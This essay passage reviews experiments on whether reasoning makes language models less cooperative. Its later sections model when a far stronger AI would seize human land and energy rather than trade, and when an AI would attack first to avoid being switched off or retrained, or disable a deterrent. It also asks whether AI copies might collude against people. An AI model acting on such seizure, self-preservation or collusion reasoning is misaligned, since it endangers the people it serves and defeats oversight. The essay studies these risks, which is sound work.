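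One explanation is that people intuitively follow habits that work well in everyday life, where they usually meet again or hear about each other's behaviour. Someone with time to think notices that being selfish in an anonymous game has no later consequences, and keeps the money. Adam Bear and Rand turned this idea into an evolutionary model in 2016, and Bear, Kagan and Rand restated and extended it in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (2017).

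In the model, agents face two kinds of encounter. A fraction p have later consequences, and in these each player earns b − c if both cooperate and nothing otherwise. The rest are one-off donation games. Agents who rely on intuition act the same way in both kinds because they can't tell them apart. Deliberating lets an agent distinguish them, but it takes time and attention, which reduces the agent's payoff by an amount that varies at random between 0 and d.

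Suppose everyone else cooperates by habit. An agent with the same habit gains b − c in a fraction p of its encounters and loses c in the remaining 1 − p. An agent that defects by habit avoids the loss but misses the gain. Cooperating is therefore the better habit if

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, or p > c/b

An agent with this habit can still save c by noticing that an encounter is one-off. A fraction 1 − p of encounters are one-off, so deliberating saves c(1 − p) on average, and the agent should deliberate only when doing so reduces its payoff by less than that. With b = 4, c = 1, d = 1 and p = 0.8, the agent deliberates in 20 per cent of encounters and so helps in 80 per cent of one-off games, although helping in them never benefits it. At p = 0.4 it helps in only 40 per cent of them. Habitual defection is also stable at every p, but with these values of b, c and d, selection favours the cooperative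 habit once p reaches about 0.3.

In this version, deliberation can only reduce cooperation, because agents use it only to override a generous habit. But Bear and colleagues found that deliberation can increase cooperation in encounters where cooperating benefits the agents, if they can intuitively pick up some clues about the kind of encounter they are in. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) showed that a different distribution of the effort that deliberation requires can favour agents that defect by habit but cooperate after thinking, if they find that the encounter has consequences.

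In all these models, though, a deliberating agent considers only its own payoff. An agent that gave its partner's benefit a weight s above c/b would still help after thinking it over. The models can explain why reflection might make a self-interested agent less generous, but give no reason to expect the same of an agent that cares about others.

### The replications

The original finding has replicated poorly. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 new runs of the experiment, with methods fixed in advance. Players under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than players who had to wait, whereas in the original data they gave 8.6 points more.

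Those figures include everyone, even the roughly 66 per cent of players under time pressure who missed the deadline. Among players who kept to the time limits, the quick ones gave 10.37 points more than those who had to wait, compared with 15.31 in the original experiment. Leaving out the slow players can create a difference by itself, so this may not be the partial success it appears to be. Suppose half of all players are decisive and give 70 per cent, the other half are hesitant and give 50 per cent, and time pressure doesn't change what either half gives. If only the decisive players meet the deadline, the quick group averages 70 per cent, while the group that has to wait contains both kinds and averages 60. Some evidence suggests that people differ in this way. Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues found in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* that people who generally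 care about others are quicker to cooperate, while individualists are slower.

Researchers have also tried to make people rely on intuition by distracting them, tiring them or asking them to remember a time when intuition served them well. Rand's own meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), covered 67 studies and found 17.3 per cent more cooperation, or about six percentage points, when experimenters promoted intuition. As his theory predicts, it found no significant difference in games where cooperation could benefit the player.

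The effect shrank with more data. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found that encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points. This result depended on six experiments in which participants were told to rely on emotion over reason, which raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six, the effect was 1 point, which could be due to chance, and in studies with preregistered methods it was 0.79 points. A single experiment would need more than 50,000 participants to detect a true effect of 1 point.

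In *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, Rand (2019) responded with a meta-analysis of 91 experiments. He argued that Kvarven and colleagues had left out relevant games and that many of the experiments had failed to get people to follow the instructions. Kvarven and colleagues answered that including those games made no difference and that effects were no larger in experiments with better compliance. A few experiments even found the opposite effect. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, extreme time pressure made people more selfish.

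People often cooperate in anonymous one-off games. Even the slower players in the 2012 study gave more than half of their money. Telling people to rely on their feelings makes them give more, but they may take this as a hint that the experimenter wants them to be nice. There is no good evidence that thinking longer makes people in general less cooperative, so human psychology gives little reason to expect that effect in AI.

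### Early reasoning models

Deliberation reduces cooperation much more in language models than in people. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play the same four-player game 100 times in each condition. When it answered directly, it contributed 96 per cent of the time. When it first worked through five or six reasoning steps, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps the rate was 33 per cent. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

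The researchers used the same model throughout, so different training can't explain the drop. But GPT-4o generated the reasoning steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". That instruction may have increased the model's selfishness more than the extra thinking did.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from four companies. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated and the average percentage it gave away in the dictator game, where one player divides some money and the other has no say.

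| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |

Reasoning models were less generous in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Claude is the most informative case because Li and Shirado switched its extended thinking on and off, and it kept cooperating nearly every time. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without any explicit reasoning, so a model can be selfish without deliberating.

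In three other games, models could give something up to punish unfair behaviour. o1 punished less than GPT-4o in all three. As a bystander, for example, it punished 59 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4o. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished less in one game and more in the other two.

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned an average of 3,932 points. Groups of o1 cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 became more cooperative, but overall cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50. Within a group, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by exploiting them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

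Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar split in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each with 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6, so in a group of seven each token returned only about 0.23 to its contributor. Each round, the copies also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens, while Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the researchers based theirs on.

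Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deliberation itself erodes cooperation. But contributing more didn't make its groups richer. At the high setting they earned about 37 tokens per agent per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains much of the loss, since each token an agent spent on it destroyed three more, and these agents punished nearly as much as they rewarded.

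*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) tested small models in a game where a group has to invest before it gets anything back. Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper treats as the stronger reasoner, took advantage of others' contributions and its groups stagnated, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

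### Newer models and the last round

More recent reasoning models behave less like o1. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. The models' partners followed either a generous script, which always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. Before the game, the models learned whether their partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, they saw a picture of the partner's facial expression.

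Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation (62 per cent) than a bad one (42 per cent), while facial expressions had no clear overall effect. Claude 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of all rounds, about the same as the older Claude 3.5. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o. The newer models were therefore at least as cooperative overall as the older ones, but more selective about whom they cooperated with.

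De Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that the players' interests no longer conflicted. In this harmony game, cooperating earned 8 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if it didn't, while defecting earned 7 or 3 in the same two cases. The older models still cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were copying or guarding against their partner. The newer ones cooperated in every round, or in all but one when their thinking effort was set to its minimum. Careful reasoning helps cooperation here because a player who works through the payoffs can see that defecting gains nothing.

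The last round of the prisoner's dilemma, round 20, is a better test of motives. The chance of another round, w, is then zero, so a selfish player has nothing to lose by defecting, which earns 7 instead of 5 if the partner cooperates. The table shows how often, in per cent, each player cooperated with generous partners in that round.

| Player | Good reputation | No reputation | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
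| People, in an earlier experiment | 57 | 53 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 98 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 71 | 65 |
| Claude 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 | 87 | 67 | 30 |

GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 of its final rounds with generous partners, as a calculating agent would, while Claude 4.6 cooperated in all 90, as Claude 3.5 always had. Reasoning therefore doesn't affect how every model plays the end of a game in the same way, and other parts of a company's training may matter more.

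Claude's record is encouraging, but it falls short of robust prosociality. Claude 4.6 mostly defected against extortionate partners, and it usually opened with a defection against partners with a bad reputation. Its final move may also have continued a successful pattern without much thought about the partner. In CoopEval's one-round games, which had no pattern to continue, all six models always defected. A model also gives up nothing real when it forgoes two points, especially if it suspects it is being tested.

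### The red and blue buttons

The online poll that Agarwal discusses shows how an argument can override a cooperative habit. Everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If most people press blue, everybody lives, but if most press red, only those who pressed red live. Agarwal reports that language models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned explicitly more often chose red, though he warns that small changes in wording can alter their answers.

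The argument for red is that pressing it is never worse for you and sometimes better. If blue wins, everyone lives, but if red wins, only those who pressed red live. Game theorists therefore say that red weakly dominates blue. If everyone reasons this way, everyone presses red and nobody dies.

This settles the matter for a player who cares only about its own survival and whose choice has no connection with anyone else's. For a player who cares about others, the argument leaves out the case where one vote decides the result. Suppose there are 101 players, including you. If the other 100 split evenly, pressing blue saves 50 people. If fewer than 50 of them press blue, pressing blue kills you and saves nobody. So if you value every life equally, you should press blue when

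50 × P(exactly 50 others press blue) > P(fewer than 50 others press blue)

If each of the others independently has a 70 per cent chance of pressing blue, the left side is about 70 times the right. If each has a 30 per cent chance, the right side is more than a thousand times the left. If you think every number of blue votes from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the two sides are equal. The best choice therefore depends on how the other players are likely to vote, which the dominance argument doesn't take into account. Agarwal likewise concludes that someone who wants everyone to live should vote with the expected majority. He adds that saving everyone takes either a unanimous red vote or a bare majority for blue. The bare majority is easier to get, especially if small children and very trusting people will press blue anyway.

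Following the dominance argument can do harm when the voters are copies of one model. Suppose 60 of the 101 voters are copies that always choose alike. If they all press blue, everyone lives. If they follow the argument and press red, red wins and everyone who pressed blue dies. Pressing red doesn't make the copies any safer, because they would all have survived with blue too. Each copy wrongly treats the other 59 votes as fixed, when they will match its own.

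### Four explanations and how to test them

Deliberation itself is one of at least four possible reasons why some reasoning models defect so much. The drop in GPT-4o's cooperation supports this explanation, but o3-mini's rising contributions and Claude 3.7's steady cooperation are evidence against it as a general rule.

Agarwal suspects that models become less cooperative because of the habit of formal problem-solving they learn from maths and code. His explanation fits the gap between GPT-4o and o1, but it can't explain why GPT-4o became more selfish when Li and Shirado merely prompted it to reason. Better formal reasoning also helped the newer models in the harmony game.

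Instructions may also affect whether a model cooperates. A model told to earn as much as possible is following instructions when it defects. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, o1-mini still contributed very little. A prompt can also imply a goal without stating it. De Melo and colleagues told the models, as they had told human players, that their points would become lottery tickets, which suggests that points are worth having.

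Finally, a model may recognise a famous game and give the textbook answer. Textbooks teach that a rational player defects in a single prisoner's dilemma and that tit-for-tat does well in a repeated one, so recognition could make a model either less or more cooperative. De Melo and colleagues disguised their game as a choice between two investment projects, but the newer models still mentioned tit-for-tat by name when explaining their choices. We can't tell from these explanations how much recognition affected the choices, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose.

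De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their two generations of models differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. They recommend varying only how much a single fixed model is allowed to think. That would isolate the effect of deliberation, but separating all four explanations also requires varying the other three factors.

| Explanation | What the experimenter varies | Result that would support it |
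|---|---|---|
| Deliberation itself | One model's thinking budget, from none to very large | Cooperation falls as the budget grows, whatever the goal or game |
| Maths and code training | Copies of one starting model, some trained on maths and code and others for just as long on different tasks | The first group defects more, even without time to think |
| The stated goal | No goal, the player's own points or the group's total | Models defect mainly when told to maximise their own points |
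| Recognising the game | A famous game, the same game in disguise and an unfamiliar game with the same incentives | Models defect less when they can't identify the game |

The experimenter should test these factors in combination, because longer thinking might reduce cooperation only when the goal is selfish or the game is familiar. Three thinking budgets, three goals and three games make 27 conditions. Detecting a fall in cooperation from 95 to 85 per cent takes about 140 trials in each condition, or 3,780 for each version of the model. That is feasible, since de Melo and colleagues collected about 14,000 decisions from each of the older models. The experimenter should include the harmony game as a check, because a model that defects there has misread the payoffs.

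Outside researchers can vary the thinking budget, the goal and the game. Comparing kinds of training is harder because companies rarely release the intermediate versions of their best models. Researchers could make this comparison with a smaller open model, but the result might not hold for the largest ones.

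## Whether reciprocity survives a large gap in power

Most of the games in these experiments give every player the same moves and payoffs, so anyone who suffers a defection can hit back. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but couldn't retaliate. They were so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

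In Hume's view, people observe rules of justice and property because the rules are useful to them. Someone who can break the rules without ever suffering for it has no use for them. If AI becomes much more powerful than people, we will be in the position of the creatures Hume imagined, who are too weak to make people suffer for mistreating them. Reciprocity will then protect us only as long as an AI gains more by dealing with us than by taking what we have.

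### When taking pays better than trading

Suppose a strong party receives help worth b = 3 from a weak one in each round and gives up c = 1 in return. At w = 0.9, this trade is worth 20 to the strong party, the same as the lasting partnership in the earlier example. Even a completely selfish party would therefore not end the trade to seize possessions worth 15.

Now suppose the value of the weak party's help falls to b = 1.5, perhaps because machines can do most of the work. Trade is worth only 5, so the strong party gains 10 by switching to seizure. It will do so unless it expects a sanction, such as a fine or retaliation, of at least 10. In general, it keeps trading only if

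(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ V − F

where V is the value of what it could seize and F is the expected sanction, meaning the size of the sanction multiplied by its probability. With V = 15 and no sanction, b must be at least 2.5. Seizure therefore becomes the better choice while the weak party's help is still worth more than twice what it costs.

Progress in AI could change every quantity in this condition. The value of human help, b, falls as AI learns to do what people do. What the AI gives up in return for that help, c, rises if it has better uses for the energy and land that people want. V rises as AI finds more productive uses for our resources than we have, and F falls as it gets better at evading or defeating anyone who tries to punish it. The effect on w is less clear. An AI that expects to exist for a long time might also expect a long relationship with people. At w = 0.97, even help worth 1.5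 makes trade worth nearly 17, which is more than seizure would yield even if it went unpunished. But w is low if the AI expects to replace its human partners soon, however long it expects to exist.

### How much inequality cooperation can tolerate

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out how unequal players can be before reciprocity fails. In their repeated public goods game, players can differ in income and productivity. The game multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity, then divides the total equally among all players. Cooperation can last only if every player would lose more if the others stopped contributing in later rounds than it would gain by withholding its own contribution now.

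In a two-player game with a productivity of 1.6, each unit contributed becomes 1.6 units, which the players split equally. A player who contributes a unit gets 0.8 back, so withholding it gains 0.2. If there is a 0.9 chance of another round, each unit the other player would contribute in that round is worth 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). The richer player therefore has a reason to cooperate only if 0.72 times the poorer player's income is at least 0.2 times its own, which means its income can be at most 3.6 times the poorer player's.

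The limit is higher if the richer player is also the more productive one. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the more productive player can have up to 11.7 times the other's income, but the less productive player can have only about 2.4 times as much. In an online experiment with unequal pairs, Hauser and colleagues found that people earned most when the more productive partner had the larger income. In these pairs, if the poorer partner contributed everything, most richer partners did too, although this meant giving three times as much. When the less productive partner was richer, they often gave only as much as the other did, and cooperation soon broke down.

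A capable AI would probably be both richer and more productive than the people it dealt with, which is the arrangement that favours cooperation. But its income might be thousands of times theirs, and cooperation always fails in this model when one player has nearly everything. The rich player in the game also can't take the poor player's income, whereas in the real world it might be able to.

*Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to groups of any size. It found that the division of income that makes the group richest is always more unequal than the one that makes cooperation easiest to sustain. In one set of simulations, three players had productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, and the group earned most when they received 65, 35 and 0 per cent of the income respectively. The player with no income still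 got a third of the public good, but only because the rules of the game required equal shares.

### What the weak could get elsewhere

A weak party that can't retaliate may still be able to leave. In 2011 Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard modelled a game in which one player proposes how to divide a benefit and the other can refuse and look for a new partner. Each player is equally likely to propose in each encounter, so everyone can expect half the benefit on average next time. If finding another partner is easy, nobody accepts much less than half now.

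*Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015) assumes that strong individuals always make the offer when they meet someone weaker, since in practice they usually secure that advantage. The offers that weak individuals accepted still rose from almost nothing to nearly half where new partners were easy to find, but stayed very low where partners were hard to find. Division stayed nearly equal even when only 5 per cent of the population was weak, because a weak individual could refuse a bad offer and wait for another weak partner.

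This result is hopeful, but it assumes that two weak individuals produce as much together as a weak one and a strong one. Suppose a person and an AI can produce 100 together, while two people can produce only 10. A person who leaves the AI can expect about 5 from working with another person, so the AI needs to offer only slightly more than 5. The model also assumes that the strong can't force anyone to deal with them or stop the weak from dealing with one another. Debove and colleagues accept that fairness could not evolve if the strong could coerce their partners. They think guarding partners would take the strong too much time, but an AI could watch many people at once.

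According to *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, partners' other opportunities also determine their shares when the fair division is unequal. DeScioli (2013) objects that people often consider prices in competitive markets unfair, which they would not do if supply and demand determined their idea of fairness. If he is right, an AI that learned fairness by bargaining in such a market might consider 5 out of 100 a fair share for a person, while most people would not.

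### Ants and comparative advantage

People who doubt that a superintelligent AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who works on AI forecasting, took the comparison literally and concluded that ants could do many useful jobs for us, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, or keeping other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so five dollars' worth of sugar might hire them to clean the floor of a small cafeteria, which is less than a person would charge.

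We can't force ants to provide these services, and Grace thinks we don't trade for them because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give in return. Even a simple message, such as "go over there and we won't kill you", would benefit both sides. AI systems can talk to us, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply.

Critics reply that people can communicate with dogs but don't trade with them as equals. We own dogs, decide which ones breed, and usually kill those that attack us. Communication makes trade possible, but it doesn't stop the stronger party from preferring ownership. The message about moving is also closer to a threat than a trade, and is the kind of bargain Hume's creatures could expect. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything we do eventually, though not necessarily as soon as it becomes very powerful.

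Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of other work. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its computers if its own computing power had more valuable uses.

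Comparative advantage explains why two parties can both gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't imply that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking what the weaker one has. Trade protects the weaker party only while its work is worth more to the stronger party than the resources that keep it alive. Suppose an AI earns $4 a day from a person's work after paying their wages, but could earn $10 a day by computing with the land and energy that keep the person alive. The AI gains from the trade, but it would gain more by taking the land and energy and letting the person die.

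Salib and Goldstein accept this. They think people would be safer if AI were short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive, than if it were short of energy. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. It seems risky to count on chips remaining the bottleneck, because an AI that could build more chips would also need more energy to run them.

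### A superintelligence that can trade or steal

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. He then removes people's protections one at a time.

| What people can rely on | What the AI does | Condition |
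|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Buys the zinc | Imposing sanctions costs people less than putting up with theft |
| Rival AIs to which they can flee | Takes only some of it | The AI is patient enough |
| The AI's interest in what they will produce later | Taxes them | The AI is patient enough |
| Their ability to withhold production | Pays in advance | The AI values later delivery enough |

Once the AI is too strong to punish, Thompson finds that it never buys zinc that people have already produced, because stealing is always cheaper. But an AI that takes everything reduces its later income, either because people flee or because they have little reason to go on producing. Suppose it can steal 10 now and 2 in every later round, or take 4 in every round. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. Limited taking is at least as good for the AI when

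4/(1 − d) ≥ 10 + 2d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 0.75

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. An all-powerful AI without rivals would then behave like a dictator who taxes his subjects but leaves them enough to keep working.

The bleakest case is an AI with only one opportunity to deal with people. It will steal any surplus they produce, so they produce only enough to live on. That leaves little to steal, and the AI has to pay in advance to get more. Suppose it wants zinc that would be worth 5 on delivery, and ignoring people and using its time elsewhere is worth 3. It will pay in advance if its discount factor, d, is at least 0.6. Thompson adapted this from a model of how traders dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that people suffer the worst outcome only if they can't impose sanctions, can't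 escape and face an impatient AI.

In all these cases, the AI needs people to produce the zinc. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, but a patient AI could invest in machines to replace people, even though patience protects them in Thompson's model. Suppose taxing people brings in 4 a round, while machines on the same land would bring in 6 but take 20 to build. The extra 2 a round is worth 2/(1 − d) in total. At d = 0.8 that is 10, less than the 20 needed to build the machines, so the AI keeps taxing people. At d = 0.99 it is 200, so the AI replaces them.

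The less extreme outcomes he describes can also be terrible. He acknowledges that a dominant AI might enslave people, and argues that it would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised their output. But it would have no reason to feed anyone too old or ill to work. He also suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to stop harming them by accident, for example through pollution, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

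### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein want the law to make peaceful trade more attractive before AI becomes that powerful. At present an AI is its owner's property, and a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it. A sufficiently capable AI would therefore have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

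To solve this problem, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, and in the model each is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. A peace treaty wouldn't work, because no court would be left to enforce it after an attack. Nor would a right not to be switched off, because the AI couldn't trust people to respect that right as its abilities grew.

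This calculation ignores the chance that the trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just increase the number of bargains needed, but it could also make the total too small to outweigh attacking. If each bargain is followed by another with probability w, the bargains are worth 3/(1 − w) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when w is above 0.9994. At w = 0.999, trade is worth 3,000, so attacking is still better. Their best defence is that people and AI systems could make millions of bargains a day, so a breakdown between one bargain and the next would be extremely unlikely.

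Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the chance that the other will trade is above one in two. If it is worth 10,000, a chance above one in six is enough. Legal rights could therefore reduce the trust that peace requires, but some would still be needed.

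Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes conflict between people less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the groups had comparable abilities, and neither could replace the other's work with machines.

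Their example of the Portuguese Inquisition is more relevant to a large gap in power. Inquisitors targeted the richest Jewish merchants because they could confiscate the merchants' assets. This damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition kept what it took while the whole country bore the loss. Even if AI systems as a group gained from trading with people, a single AI might similarly gain more by robbing them. Enforceable property rights are meant to prevent this, but they work only while the courts are stronger than the robber.

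The scheme also depends on people continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that human labour would have to remain valuable once AI systems had bought the resources they wanted. They mention a possible deterrent, an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AI if an AI seized power. In the earlier example, cutting V from 15 to below 5 would make trade the better choice again. But the system could go off by mistake, and a capable AI might disable it before seizing power.

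### Concern that outlasts the bargain

All these proposals use reciprocity as a continuing incentive, and that incentive disappears when the stronger party no longer gains from reciprocating. But if reciprocity had first led an AI to care about people, the AI could keep caring after the incentive was gone, as some human motives have persisted after losing their original functions.

In the example where trade is worth 5 and seizure 15, suppose that seizure would harm people by 100 and that the AI gives this harm a weight s in its own goals. Seizure is then worth 15 − 100s to the AI, so it keeps trading if s is at least 0.1. At s = 0.1, its concern for people deters seizure as much as a sanction of 10 would, and the AI can't escape this concern by becoming stronger than the police. But a fixed amount of concern may not be enough if seizure becomes more profitable. If the AI learned to make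 60 from what it could seize, s would have to be at least 0.55.

Such concern would also have to develop while people still had something to offer. Training has not reliably produced it. The models that Piche and colleagues trained to cooperate took more from partners who always cooperated than from partners who could retaliate. A more direct test would train agents among partners who can retaliate, then stop the training and take away that power. Agents that had learned only an incentive should begin to exploit their partners once they noticed the change. Agents that had come to care should go on treating them fairly. (Parental care shows that strong creatures can care for helpless ones, but it didn't evolve through reciprocity.)

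Human history shows that concern for the weak can be unreliable. Hume thought that kindness would restrain the strong where justice did not, but he also wrote that Europeans had considered themselves so superior to Native Americans that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The two groups also traded extensively in furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, beads that Native Americans made from shells, as legal currency. This trade did not stop the colonists from taking most of the land. They needed Native American hunters to supply furs, but they could farm the land without them.

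Hume's other human example is women, whom many societies had prevented from owning property. He thought their charm usually won them a share of men's rights. But married women in England did not gain full control of their property until 1882, even though most of the men who made the laws had wives, mothers or daughters. The powerful can evidently feel affection for the weak for centuries without granting them secure rights.

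Being useful to the strong doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Beekeepers take a colony's honey and often feed the bees sugar syrup in its place, so the colony survives to make more. This is close to what Thompson expects from a patient AI. Beekeepers also replace a queen that stops being productive.

People have sometimes given up large gains to protect those weaker than themselves. Debove and colleagues cite the movements against slavery and for civil rights as signs of a widespread human urge to defend the weak. But enslaved people could revolt, escape and argue their case, so they were never as powerless as Hume's creatures. Farm animals are much closer to being that powerless, and most of the many people who feel sympathy for them still eat them.

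## Whether AI agents cooperate with one another at humans' expense

AI systems that trusted one another could take what people have sooner than a single system could. Hendrycks expects copies of a model to favour each other over people, as relatives favour each other. Human history is another reason to worry, since people often help their own group by attacking another.

### Generosity and war

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, tried to explain how parochial altruism could evolve when both generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders are handicaps. They simulated 20 groups of 26 foragers, each either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce 0.02 that the whole group shared, so it got back less than a tenth of what it gave up. Only tolerant foragers gained from contact with a friendly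 group, receiving 0.001 for each of its tolerant members, or 0.026 if all 26 were tolerant. Within any group, selection therefore favoured tolerant foragers who contributed nothing.

War reversed this. Only parochial altruists fought, and the chance that a hostile meeting became a war equalled the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are fighters, a hostile meeting leads to war one time in five. The stronger group wins 60 per cent of these wars, and the rest are draws. In either case, about 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children take the places of the dead.

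The simulation outlined in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* began with no altruistic or parochial members. Mutation introduced both traits, and the population then spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15 per cent of members were altruistic and about 15 per cent were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85 per cent, and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. The change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations.

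The result depends on frequent, lethal conflict between small groups, and it weakens when groups are larger or migration is higher. Choi and Bowles also assumed that tolerant altruists never fight, even to defend their neighbours, so in their model only altruists who are hostile to outsiders fight to protect their own group. They acknowledged that nobody had found genes like those in their model, and that teaching can redirect or override human parochialism.

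Most scholars now find the genetic version of the theory implausible, according to Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*. They tested a cultural version on 1,121 people, measuring generosity separately from bias against outsiders. Among German students, German football fans and American party supporters, more generous people tended to be less biased. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people living near a violent border were more generous to their own group than people in the interior were, but no more biased against outsiders. So generosity doesn't have to come with hostility, and developers may be able to make AI agents generous without also making them hostile to outsiders.

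### What could play the part of war

AI training rarely includes anything like a war, but agents do compete in teams. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between six copies of a small model. Qwen3 cooperated in 22 per cent of rounds when the copies played as individuals, 23 per cent when two teams played only each other, and 32 per cent when teammates also played among themselves. The figures for Phi-4 were 21, 13 and 43 per cent. Most of the increase in the last condition came from games between teammates. A third model, Cogito, cooperated most when it played only the rival team, but it showed the poorest understanding of the game.

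This looks like the human pattern, but the researchers had told the agents in teams to aim for a high group score, so they may have just been following instructions. The experiment also didn't change any model's weights. Training that rewarded agents whenever their team beat another would be closer to Choi and Bowles's model. Competition between AI companies is a weaker parallel to war between groups, because human customers help decide which company wins, whereas only the two groups fighting a war decide its outcome.

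### Arbitrary groups

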